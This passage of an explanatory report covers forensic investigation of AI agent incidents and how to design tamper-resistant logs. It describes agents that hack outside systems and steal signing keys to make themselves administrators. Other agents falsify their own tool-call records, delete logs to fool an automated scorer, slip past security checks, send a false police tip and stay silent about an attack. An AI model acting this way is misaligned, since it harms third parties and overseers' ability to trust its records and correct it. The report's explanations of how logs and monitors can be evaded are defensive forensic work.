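| Probing other sites | Activity aimed at US health and financial regulators, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic | The full extent of the probing |

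Majid and colleagues established a lot in two days and carefully distinguished attempts from successes. But they could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible.

Finding no sign of access to sensitive data should reassure an investigator only to the extent that public records would have revealed it. If the records would have revealed access nine times out of ten, finding no sign of it is ten times as probable if no access occurred as if it had (1 ÷ 0.1), which is strong reassurance. If they would have revealed it only one time in ten, the ratio is about 1.1 (1 ÷ 0.9), which is hardly any. Nobody knows the true rate here, but every missing record lowers it.

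Some evidence disappeared because the wiki's administrator deleted many of the agents' pages, an ordinary response to a site filling up with strange messages. The June 21 post was one of the deleted pages and survives only because somebody had saved a copy.

Majid and colleagues had neither the websites' own logs nor OpenAI's transcripts, which could have shown what the agents received.

### Erased records and the question of a cover-up

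Press coverage overstated the evidence. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, begins by saying that the agents tried to erase traces of their activity. A few paragraphs later, it reports that Asymmetric could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate. A reader who saw only the headline would think intent had been established, and even the later sentence presents the cover-up as fact.

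The story's two main supporting facts are that the agents opened private accounts on a web service, which hid their searches from public view, and that they created temporary email inboxes, one of which would delete itself after 48 hours. Both are real losses of evidence. But an agent that needs an address to register for an account might choose a disposable inbox because it is free and immediate, and disposable inboxes normally expire. An agent that wanted to hide is therefore only slightly more likely to create one than an agent that just wanted to register. Majid and colleagues themselves discuss the accounts mainly as a way for the agents to gain capabilities.

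AFP also mentions OpenAI's admission that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own activity logs in internal tests. This makes deliberate concealment more plausible in general, but it is not evidence about these accounts. OpenAI found that the models in those tests were trying to fool automated graders, and it found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

The agents' reasoning when they chose the inbox or the private account would be much better evidence. The headline would be justified if an agent had written that it wanted to avoid leaving a public report, but without such a statement the headline is a guess.

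### The false police tip and Anthropic's search

In the Philadelphia case, the operator, Anthropic, was the first to find the evidence, 72 days after the incident. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the false tip of July 18 until Anthropic came across it in its test logs on September 28.

The police had little chance of working out that the tip came from an AI model. The model had written that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny, quoting Anthropic's October report, notes that the webpage gave no description of the perpetrator. This is a good sign that the tip was false, but it would not have pointed to an AI model, because people send vague and false tips too. The attribution depended entirely on Anthropic having kept the transcript and searched it. Had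 the company kept its test records for only 30 days, the tip would probably have remained anonymous.

Anthropic had searched its records in July, but only those from cybersecurity tests. The tip came from a different kind of test, in which nobody expected trouble. An operator that searches only the tests it considers dangerous will miss harm done in other tests.

The October report covered other unintended actions, in which Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

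Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these cases, since it could probably have kept quiet about the tip without anyone finding out. Because operators can withhold incidents, such reports show only what an operator looked for, found and chose to disclose. A company that reports more incidents than its competitors may simply be searching harder.

### Agent identifiers and signed traffic

The police would have had a better chance if the tip had come with a reliable agent identifier. This is a code attached to an agent's requests that links them to an operator and, ideally, to a particular run. Much like a number plate, it lets a site owner with a complaint find out whom to contact. The operator can then use the code to find the right transcript.

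A plain label is easy to fake. Most programs that visit websites already send a line of text identifying themselves, and anyone can change it. Signed traffic fixes this with cryptography. One proposal, Web Bot Auth, builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard published in 2024, and works roughly as follows:

1. The operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private one secret and publishes the other at a web address it controls.
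2. When an agent makes a request, the operator's system uses the private key to sign details such as the site's name and an expiry time, and attaches the signature.
3. The site fetches the published key and checks the signature. If it is valid, somebody with the private key signed the request, and the expiry time makes it hard to reuse later.

The signature identifies whoever controls the key, which is normally the operator. It doesn't show who made the model, who gave the agent its instructions or whether the agent followed them. The code for the run can be meaningless to everyone except the operator, so a site would not learn the name of an ordinary user whose agent visited it.

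In the case of the false tip, a signature could have led the police to Anthropic in July, because the company was running the agent openly and had no reason to hide. The police would still have had to store the signature with the tip and notice that something was wrong, but the tip had gone to spam.

Signing requests would have helped much less at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have signed requests as they left its approved internet gateway, but the agents had found other ways out. They also worked through someone else's machine, whose requests would have carried its owner's signature or none. Signing has the same weakness in the Australian case, because when an agent uses a public web service to open a page, the page's owner sees a visit from the service. A signature could survive that step only if the service recorded who had made the request and passed that information on.

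Agents may also steal signing keys. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained Artifactory's key for signing access passes and used it to make themselves administrators. An agent that obtained another operator's key for signing web traffic could produce valid signatures in that operator's name, which would make a persuasive false flag. Operators therefore need to keep the signing system out of their agents' reach and be able to cancel a key quickly.

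Identifiers are useful inside a company too. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same Artifactory log-in, so a record of that log-in could trace an action to a large group of agents but not to a single run. Separate log-ins would have made individual agents easier to trace, at least until the agents began creating their own accounts.

An operator who means harm can leave the signature off, and someone running an open-weight model privately has no provider to add one. As long as most automated traffic is unsigned, websites can infer almost nothing from a missing signature. If most honest operators signed their agents' requests, a missing signature would be more informative, and websites could restrict unsigned agents or examine them more closely. But an agent controlling an ordinary web browser can still look much like a person, and sites can't require an agent's signature from every human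 visitor.

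## Checking an agent's own record for gaps and false entries

Once investigators have traced an incident to an operator, much of what they can still learn comes from the transcript. In the Hugging Face case, transcripts connected the break-in to two models, a test and individual runs. But a suspect agent that can run commands on a machine may be able to interfere with what the machine reports back, and so with the transcript. Investigators therefore need to check whether the transcript is complete, whether anyone changed it later, and whether it was true when written.

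It makes sense to do the checks in that order, because nobody can test a missing entry, and there is little point in checking whether an entry was true before checking whether it is the original. The checks also get harder. A gap shows up when another record contains something the transcript lacks, and a later change shows up when two copies differ. An entry that was false from the start appears in every copy, so only a separate record of the event can expose it.

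METR's investigation with a Redwood researcher covered all three problems and provides the most detailed public evidence on how far an agent's transcript can be trusted.

| Question | Finding, from about 1,300 transcripts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the agents' message-board activity did the transcripts contain? | A bit over 90% | Estimated from 100 messages |
| How many agents showed clear interest in altering transcripts? | At least 20% | Looser criteria had given about 50% |
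| How many transcripts contained falsified tool-call records? | At least 96, or some 7% | The search missed some known cases |
| Did any agent edit its transcript afterwards? | No successful case found | The investigators could not rule it out |

### Finding what is missing

An investigator can test whether the transcripts are complete by taking events from another record and looking for them in the transcripts. METR did this with its sample of 100 messages from the agents' board. It found the exact action for 93 messages, only the agent for six, and neither for one.

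The transcripts included the agents that wrote 99 of the 100 messages, so hardly any of the agents that posted were missing altogether. But the transcripts lacked the action itself for seven messages, which is why the investigators put their coverage of activity at only a bit over 90%. With a sample of 100, the true figure could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%.

Most of the six partly traced messages fell into gaps in the record. Three were written between half an hour and three and a half hours after the writer's transcript broke off. Two came from a period that one agent lost when its container, the isolated environment in which it ran, reset to an earlier state. An operator can therefore hand over a transcript for every agent and still omit the period when an incident happened.

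A separate estimate suggested that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. That is compatible with two messages in 100, but the estimate relied on the assumption that the resets whose length METR could measure were typical of the rest.

The tracing test can find gaps in the transcripts only where the message board still has an entry, so it would miss an action that no agent posted about or one whose message had also disappeared. The board was not an independent record, since the agents could write to it. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the cluster it ran on, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never succeed, and thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the copy. That seems right for the days METR studied, when the agents had little reason to delete their messages.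 But METR had no transcripts from July 19, when deletion would have been easiest.

Numbered entries make gaps easier to find. The agents split files into pieces to fit them on the board, usually numbering the pieces so that other agents could put them back together. Of the 5,855 files the investigators identified, they could decode 4,489, or 77%. The rest showed clear signs of being incomplete or damaged. An examiner can tell from the numbering that something is missing and roughly how much, but a missing piece is poor evidence of deletion, because an agent might have stopped halfway through sending the file.

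A record can also have missing times, which METR replaced with estimates. To test the method, it hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimated each from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the recorded time, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, and a hidden time is easy to estimate when another is close by.

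Errors in the estimated times could easily mislead an investigator. One search result seemed to show an agent falsifying its record before the message board existed. An investigator who accepted that result could have concluded that the agents learned to falsify records much earlier than they did. The investigators concluded that the entries were probably out of order, the estimated time was badly wrong, or the entry was not a falsification.

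### Looking for later changes

Many agents had a motive to edit their transcripts afterwards, because doing so would have removed the evidence that they had seen the answer to their test without working it out. They expected the automated scorer to disqualify them if it detected this, and they called an agent in this position "poisoned".

Some of the agents edited or deleted the logs on their own machines. This did not affect the transcripts METR read, because a different system had recorded them. The agents usually recognised that the scorer was unlikely to rely on the local copies. Researchers reported in September 2026 that most of the commercial agents they tested could also alter their own local traces. An investigator therefore needs to know which system made a log, and whether the agent could access it, before relying on it.

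The investigators searched the real transcripts for agents that had succeeded in changing earlier entries and found none. They acknowledged that successful tampering might have erased all evidence of itself, but argued that this would be so far beyond the small tests they saw that they would have expected to see some attempts in between.

This argument is fairly strong for the period up to July 13. The agents regularly announced their discoveries on the board, and a method for cleaning up a transcript would have been very popular. METR saw no such announcement, although it did not look for one thoroughly. The argument is much weaker for July 13 to July 19, because agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure then and the investigation did not cover those days.

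People can change transcripts too. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts it handed over, and METR noticed no sign that it had. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but outside investigators would not have to rely on the operator's word if they could check each transcript against a hash held by someone other than the operator since the transcript was first stored.

### Entries that were false when written

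In at least 96 transcripts, the record of a tool call did not match what had happened. One transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST", returned immediately. The agent's reasoning text confirms that this was a deliberate test and that it had worked.

All the falsifications the investigators found, including this one, were easy to see. They were small tests, and none was part of a larger deception. The preparations were also visible in the transcripts. Seeing them helps an examiner, because once an agent has prepared to falsify its tool calls, all later tool calls in that transcript are open to doubt, even those that look normal.

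The signs became weaker as the agents improved. At least 30 agents had falsified a record by the end of July 9, but the genuine result still appeared next to the false text. By July 11, the false result could replace the genuine one.

METR nearly missed the falsified tool calls. Its first search for deception did not find them, and it learned only during its third visit to OpenAI that they had succeeded, after following up an earlier result and searching specifically for tampering. Even that search missed cases, including one by PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the message board. The figure of 96 is therefore a minimum, and it excludes any falsifications that were too convincing to recognise from the transcript.

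The falsified entries do not undermine the attribution of the break-in. Hugging Face's own records show the attack arriving, and the agents had no apparent way to make those records match an invented story. The false entries matter more for conclusions that depend on one agent's transcript, such as whether a command ran or what it returned. Investigators can test each conclusion by checking whether it holds without the doubtful entries.

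Even a valid signature, which shows who wrote an entry, does not show that the entry is true. On July 13 an agent admitted on the message board that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name. The agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the messages on the board. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

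### OpenAI's account of the same logs

In a technical report published the same day as METR's findings, OpenAI states that none of the attempts it saw its models make to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But METR found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given it, and assumed that a scorer checking how agents got their answers would have read similar transcripts. The two accounts appear to conflict.

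OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its answer. The agents had learned about this check from the test's published paper and code. Because the grader never used the transcript for this purpose, a false transcript could not have misled it, and the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

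That does not explain the statement about monitors, which examine reasoning text and tool calls. There are several ways to reconcile it with the 96 transcripts:

- **The monitors may read a different log.** OpenAI might keep a record of each command made beyond the agent's reach, and have given METR another version.
- **"Affected" may mean "changed afterwards".** The log could be an accurate record of the text that came back to the agent, even though that text was false. Nobody would have altered the log, but it would still mislead a reader.
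- **OpenAI may have been describing other attempts.** The statement covers only what the company observed, and it comes in a discussion of cheating during both training and testing. It may not include the cases that METR found.

OpenAI could show whether its statement is right by publishing the entry that matches "SPOOFTEST" in the log its monitors read, and comparing both entries with a record of the command that actually ran. If the monitors' log contained the real command and its result, the statement would be right and METR would have had a less accurate copy. If it contained "SPOOFTEST", the statement would be true only in the sense that nobody edited the log later.

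For now, METR's finding deserves more weight because it includes a count and an example, while OpenAI's does not identify which logs it refers to. Neither organisation had checked the other's claim. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and verifying it was outside the scope of the investigation.

### How many entries to check

An investigator who cannot check a whole transcript can check a random sample of entries against independent records. For example, if a transcript records a request to a website, the website's own log should show the same request at about the same time. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the entries are false and that a check always exposes a false one. The chance that a single check finds nothing wrong is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* checks find at least one false entry is:

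1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the entries are false, 100 checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one false entry (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and 300 checks have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Finding rarer false entries takes far more checks.

| Share of entries that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
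| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

If 300 checks find no false entries, the share of false entries in the record is probably below 1%, because a higher share would produce that result less than 5% of the time. But a record of 100,000 entries could still contain almost 1,000 false ones.

The investigator cannot use METR's 7% figure directly in the formula, because it is a share of transcripts, not entries. If, to take an invented example, each transcript contained 5,000 tool calls and each falsified transcript contained five false ones, only seven tool calls in 100,000 would be false, and 300 random checks would find one about 2% of the time. If the investigator instead picked 42 whole transcripts at random, there would be a 95% chance that at least one contained a false entry, but finding it by checking every tool call would take 210,000 checks. When falsifications are this rare, it is much better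 to search every transcript for known signs, as METR did, and use random checks to estimate what the search missed.

Random checks are also likely to miss a single false entry, even an important one. If a record has 10,000 entries and only the one that identifies the culprit is false, a random check of 300 entries has a 3% chance of including it. Investigators should check every entry on which the attribution depends and sample only the rest.

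The formula assumes that checking a false entry always exposes it. If an independent record would expose a false entry only half the time, the chance of finding at least one with 100 checks falls from 63% to 39%. Some entries have no independent record at all. The "SPOOFTEST" command only printed a word on the agent's own machine, so no website or outside company would have had a record to compare it with. A sample drawn only from actions that reached outside systems would leave out all entries like this one, so finding no false entries in that sample would not show whether the omitted entries were accurate.

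Investigators also need to rule out innocent causes before they count a mismatch as a false entry. Clocks may be out of sync, a website's operator may have deleted its log, or a request may have failed before it reached the site. If such causes produce a mismatch for one true entry in 100, an investigator who checks 300 entries should expect about three mismatches even if every entry is true.

Checks that start from the transcript can find false entries but not missing ones. An investigator can find missing entries only by starting from the independent record, as METR did with the message board, so a proper examination needs both kinds of check.

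### Accidental loss

Even when an agent has something to hide, a gap in its record may be accidental, because the resets also erased activity. If they erased 3% to 4% of it at random, about 40 to 50 of the 1,300 transcripts would have an accidental gap at any given moment. Anyone who searched the whole set for a gap at a suspicious moment would almost certainly find one.

According to METR, the resets came in waves, and the two largest were late on July 10 and early on July 11. Agents first extracted files from a Hugging Face server at about 4:40 that morning. Many accidental gaps therefore fall within hours of one of the most important steps in the attack, which makes them even more misleading.

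An investigator can check whether other runs lost records at the same time. A reset that affected dozens of agents with different tasks probably had a common technical cause. So did the sudden end of a large share of the runs at about 1:30 on July 12, which the investigators could not explain but attributed to some outside process. A gap in only one agent's records that began just after it did something incriminating would be much more suspicious.

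Accidental resets also erased the agent's memory of the lost period. One agent's reasoning text shows that it found its own messages on the board and did not remember sending them. This is good evidence that the agent had not merely removed entries from its transcript, because it would normally still remember what it had done.

It is weaker evidence that the reset was an accident. Some poisoned agents hoped to cause a reset because it would remove recent entries, and such a reset would have erased their memory as well. The best evidence would be what the agent wrote before the gap. METR found no sign that any agent caused a reset on purpose, but it did find weak evidence that agents' experiments with falsifying tool calls had set off some resets. In those cases the loss would be an accident that resulted from attempted deception.

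Operators can also lose evidence. OpenAI's rebuild of Artifactory in early July cleared the agents' earlier message board as a side effect. An investigator could look for the missing messages in the old server's preserved storage.

### Concealment from a scorer and from people

When an agent has tried to conceal something, investigators still need to know whom it was hiding it from. In every case METR saw in which an agent gave a reason for altering its transcript, that reason was to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI found the same.

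Whom an agent meant to deceive matters for judging how dangerous it was. An agent that falsifies a test result to get a better score is cheating, while one that falsifies it to hide a break-in is resisting oversight. But the intended target makes little difference to the evidence, because a false entry stays in the transcript and will mislead any investigator who believes it, whoever it was written for. Investigators can establish that an entry is false, but they need separate proof of whom it was meant to deceive.

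Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. In the examples METR saw, the agent was only trying to get around a check that blocked its next step. These examples are evidence of deliberate evasion, but not of a plan to defeat a later investigation.

Attempts to deceive people were rare in the transcripts, and most examples were ambiguous. In the clearest ones, agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes at Hugging Face. Such descriptions are normally meant for human readers, so the wording is some evidence of intent even if the agent never wrote down whom it wanted to mislead. In another case, an agent considered keeping a method off the message board, apparently in part because wider use might lead someone to fix the flaw.

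| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental loss | Many unrelated runs have gaps at the same time; the agent has forgotten the period too | The agent had written about wanting those entries gone |
| Concealment from a scorer | Reasoning about scores and disqualification; changes limited to what a scorer would read | The agent also misled people who had nothing to do with the test |
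| Concealment from people | Reasoning about staff or investigators; false explanations written for a human reader | The agent left plain evidence where people would be likely to look |

An agent can fail to report wrongdoing without hiding it. METR searched for agents that considered telling a human about the cheating or the attack. It found between three and six, and none of them told a human. One reasoned that reporting was not its task, and others saw no easy way to report. Although these agents did nothing to stop the attack, they did not damage the record of it.

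### What reasoning text can establish

Most of these judgements about intent come from reasoning text, which can be very informative. One agent deleted local files after it had poisoned itself, and wrote, "External scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps." This shows that the deletion was deliberate, that the agent had the scorer in mind, and that it doubted the deletion would work, none of which the deleted files alone would have shown.

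The reasoning text is more credible because the agents do not seem to have written it for an audience. METR looked for agents that planned to manipulate their reasoning text to fool the scorer and found none, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. The investigators did not know why the agents were so unconcerned, but suggested it might be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. If so, reasoning text from a model trained differently could be less candid. An agent that expected investigators to read its reasoning could also be less candid.

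Even candid text can be hard to interpret. An agent described one way of loading code as "less suspicious", which could refer to a person's suspicion or an automated filter's. The AI model that METR used to analyse the transcript interpreted it as referring to a filter, with some support from the surrounding text. Another agent considered removing evidence from its transcript, asked itself whether that would be ethical, and decided that an edit would probably be detectable. It evidently knew that the edit might be wrong, but the published passage does not show who or what it expected to detect it.

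The absence of a statement in an agent's transcript is weaker evidence than its presence. An agent may act on a consideration that it never writes down, or write it in a part of the transcript that a reset later erases. As with the public records in the Australian case, a missing statement is reassuring only if an agent that was hiding something from people would usually have mentioned it. OpenAI describes its models as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive graders, which suggests that they would often be explicit about deceiving people too. But explicit attempts are the easiest to find, so OpenAI's impression may be biased.

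Reasoning text also cannot prove that an action took place. An agent may write that it has deleted a file when the command failed, or plan a deletion and never carry it out. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in altering transcripts, but the investigators found falsified tool calls in only about 7% of transcripts, so for most of the interested agents there is evidence only of interest. An investigator needs the tool call to show what the agent tried to do, and an independent record to show what happened.

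Outsiders can check only a little of this evidence. METR's private findings for OpenAI included more than 100 passages of original reasoning text, but OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased many of the others and marked where it was unsure what the agent had meant. This was careful, but a paraphrase includes interpretation, and the two sides in a dispute about intent may disagree about the exact words.

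## Deciding what to log about an agent and who keeps the log

METR could find gaps in the agents' transcripts only because the message board happened to hold a second record of the same activity. An organisation that runs agents can avoid relying on such luck by deciding in advance what to record and who will keep the record.

### Fields that answer an investigator's questions

The simplest way to choose the fields is to start from what an investigator will ask.

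| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Which agent and model acted? | An identifier for the run, the agent software's version, the exact model version and its settings |
| Who was it working for? | The operator, and the user or schedule that started the run |
| What was it told? | Standing instructions, the user's request, and any email, webpage or document that reached the model |
| What did it do? | Each tool call with its full arguments, result and errors |
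| What did that change? | The state of the file, account or shopping basket before and after |
| What gave it access? | Which credential it used, what the credential allowed, and where the agent got it |
| When did it act? | Start and end times, from a clock that the agent cannot set |
| Which other agents took part? | Identifiers of the parent run and any child runs, with the instructions passed between them |
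| Who approved it? | The person, the time, the exact action on their screen and their answer |

The list is long because different causes can produce the same harm. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. If an agent deletes the wrong customer's records, the scaffolding may have cut off an error message (a system factor), an email may have contained a hidden instruction (a contextual factor), or the model may have had the right information and misread the request (a cognitive error). Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" without implying that the model has a human-like mind.

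The customer's records are gone in all three cases. Investigators can test the first explanation with logs from the scaffolding's components and the second with the text of the email. Reasoning text and the model's actions are relevant to all three, within the limits already described. Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording whether the agent gained access to each tool with the user's credentials, with the developer's, or by creating its own account. That information would have been very useful to OpenAI's investigators in July.

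Investigators cannot tell from a valid credential why an agent acted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four allied countries, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because the agent's account had permission for everything it did. An investigator would need to see what reached the agent just before the payments to notice the problem.

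Approvals need the same detail. A manager's approval of "process this month's invoices" is weak evidence that the manager approved any particular payment, however securely the system signed the approval.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and compared 16 approaches to logging. Most approaches recorded operational details such as inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer recorded the agent's reasoning or permissions. Some software tries to reconstruct missing reasoning from the model's inputs and outputs. The result may be a useful hypothesis, but investigators should not present it as a record.

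### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The most important design choice is that the agent must not be able to write to, pause or delete the log that investigators will use to judge it. Otherwise, it could add false entries, leave a gap where the evidence matters most, or remove evidence already recorded.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious add-on or tool can overwrite. A forensic practitioner's essay, *When the AI lies to its own logs*, calls such a log an "untrusted witness".

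An agent can erase evidence without trying to hide anything. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Withholding access to the logs would certainly have prevented this, whereas better judgement by the model only might have.

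A separate program should therefore write the log, using an account the agent has no credentials for, and immediately send each entry to a machine the agent cannot reach. The agent can still keep its own notes, which are worth preserving, but investigators should treat them as they would a suspect's statements.

Separate recorders can also help detect incidents. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's alert of July 19 concerned requests to the systems that manage accounts and access. The alert did not depend on anyone reading the agents' transcripts.

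People may also have reasons to alter a log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build the logging system and that deployers configure and protect it. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the orchestration layer (the software that distributes work among them) has to keep the records consistent. This division of labour is sensible, but any of these parties could be at fault in an incident, which is another reason to store copies or hashes of the log with an outsider.

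### Four places to put a recorder

A recorder close to the model has more information about an agent's task but is usually easier to bypass, while one close to the file or account is harder to avoid but has little information about the purpose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* makes the same point about the checks that block forbidden actions.

| Where the recorder runs | What it captures | What it misses | Main weakness |
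|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's environment | Instructions, reasoning text, tool calls and results, in order | Much of what a script does once the agent has started it | The agent may be able to alter it |
| Tool gateway, a service that passes on the agent's tool calls | Exact arguments, the credential and the tool's response | The reasons for a call, and any action that bypasses the gateway | Complete only if the agent has no other route |
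| Host or network | Programs started, files written, addresses contacted | The purpose of an action | An agent with administrator rights may be able to stop a recorder on its own machine |
| Model provider | The text sent to the model, its output and the customer's account | Whether the requested action took place | The provider may keep nothing, or only for a short time |

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the gap between the first and third rows. An agent's own log may record only that the agent ran a script successfully, while the host records that a program wrote to a file. Neither entry shows whether the file contains ordinary code or a backdoor.

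The AgentSight program runs on the host but outside the agent. It copies the agent's messages to and from the model in unencrypted form and tracks every program the agent starts. It then looks for three kinds of connection between a message and an action: the agent started the program that acted, either directly or through other programs; the action came within a fraction of a second of the model's response; or the same file name, address or command appears in both.

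The first two connections are lost if an agent schedules a task for another program to run overnight. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentLoupe* that AgentSight fails to trace delayed actions and actions by programs that the agent did not start. Their tool labels each exchange with the model and attaches the label to the files and network connections involved. When another program later uses one of those files, the label still leads back to the original exchange. In their case studies, this worked for attacks that persisted across unrelated programs.

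Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries where they record "tamper-proof". That term is too strong for a recorder on a machine the agent might take over, as agents did with OpenAI's Artifactory server. This risk is another reason to send log entries off the machine immediately.

Most of the approaches that Wang and colleagues compared record from inside the agent's software, and only a few also record from outside it. Combining the two takes some planning. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when each layer of a system keeps its own log, no single record captures a whole decision. It proposes one record per decision, to which each layer adds what it did. This would make an investigation much quicker, but the operator should also keep the separate logs, because a merged record can hide the contradictions that expose a false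 entry.

### One file change in four records

Suppose a company's agent can edit a list of suppliers through a file tool. Someone asks it to update the delivery address of supplier 114. A month later the company discovers that it has been paying a stranger, because the supplier's bank account number has changed. The four recorders hold these entries:

| Recorder | Entry for 14:02 |
|---|---|
| Agent's environment | Call 88: change the delivery address of supplier 114. Result: one line changed |
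| Tool gateway | Call 88, with the agent's credential: change the bank account number of supplier 114. Result: one line changed |
| Host | The file tool wrote to the supplier list; hashes of the file before and after |
| Model provider | Model output with call 88: change the bank account number of supplier 114 |

The transcript contradicts the gateway's log. The host's entry contains no account number, but it can still show which is right if the company has a backup of the earlier file. An investigator can apply the transcript's edit to one copy of the backup and the gateway's edit to another, then hash both. If only the second copy's hash matches the host's "after" hash, the gateway's entry describes the real change and the transcript's entry is false. The test works only if the backup matches the old file exactly and nothing else in the file changed before the host hashed it, because even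 one extra space would produce a different hash.

The provider's record helps locate the falsification. Here the model's output already contained the new account number, so the transcript became false somewhere on the company's side. If the provider had recorded a request to change the address, the investigator would instead suspect the software between the model and the gateway, perhaps a malicious add-on. The investigator still wouldn't know who wanted the money in either case. The provider's copy of the model's input might help with that, for example if it included an email containing the stranger's account number.

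The provider's record is much weaker evidence of what a tool did. Results reach the model through the scaffolding, so if something falsifies a result before the scaffolding sends it, the provider will store the same false text as the transcript. The two records would agree but count as only one source. For tool results, the investigator should rely on records from the gateway and the host.

A missing entry can also be a clue. If the host recorded a change to the file but the gateway recorded no call, the agent may have reached the file by another route, or another program may have changed it. The gateway may also have failed, in which case other agents' calls should be missing for the same period.

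### Formats that are still drafts

Records are easier to compare when they use the same fields, but there is no settled standard for agent audit logs. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still asking the public how agents could log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". It also asked how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation. Both questions appear in the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

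OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for monitoring software, is developing a format for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development", and Greptime (2026), a software company, reported in May that there was no public date for a stable version. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, software "MAY" capture what users send to the model and what it returns, but doesn't have to, so a log could follow the format and contain none of the agent's instructions.

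*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format designed more specifically for evidence. The paper is an internet draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is not an adopted standard, and the IETF's page for the March version lists it as an individual's submission, with no sign of the group's endorsement. A supplier that advertises compliance with it is therefore following one person's proposal. The August version expires in February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

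The draft usefully requires each entry to state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. An entry written afterwards cannot prove that anyone checked the action first, so the draft requires the recorder to log refusals before the action could have run. In higher-risk systems, it also requires an entry before every action that changes something outside the agent. If such an entry has no matching result, an investigator at least knows that the system approved an action and that its outcome is missing. However, the recorder itself supplies the label "before", so proving it requires a timestamp or copy from another source.

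The 12 compulsory fields omit some information an investigator would need. The field for the exact model is optional. There is no field for the operator, whose name appears only if the agent's identifier includes it. Another optional field gives the type of credential, such as an API key, but not which specific credential the agent used. The draft handles sub-agents better. Each parallel branch gets its own session, and an entry in the parent's log points to that session.

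Sharif recommends an independent recorder only for agents at the top three of five trust levels, and lets agents at the lowest two write their own logs. Sharif argues in the draft that an independent recorder has no incentive to leave anything out. This is reasonable if an outside company runs the recorder, but less so if the operator does.

Wang and colleagues point out that even a shared format does not guarantee shared meanings. One program might record "success" when a tool returns no error, while another might record it only when the task is complete.

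### Volume, privacy and secrecy

Recording from the host does not seem to slow agents down much. AgentSight increased the time for three programming tasks by 2.9% on average, with a range of 0.4% to 4.9%. However, Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with the recorder and three times without. Bao and colleagues report an average slowdown below 8% for AgentLoupe.

The volume of logged events is a bigger problem. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, a webpage with hidden instructions made an agent send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which a person could read in a few minutes. A team of six agents still produced 3,153 events after merging. Merging requires judging which events belong together, so the operator should keep the originals in case anyone disputes the result.

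Storing exactly what the model received can also waste a great deal of space, because the scaffolding sends the earlier material back at every step. Suppose a run has 200 steps and each adds 4 kilobytes of text. Saving every input in full would take:

4 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 4 × 20,100 = 80,400 kilobytes

That is about 80 megabytes, while saving each new piece once takes 0.8 megabytes. An efficient log can store each piece once and list which pieces the model received at each step. The list is essential if the scaffolding drops or shortens old material, because the investigator may need to know whether a warning was still in the model's input when the model acted.

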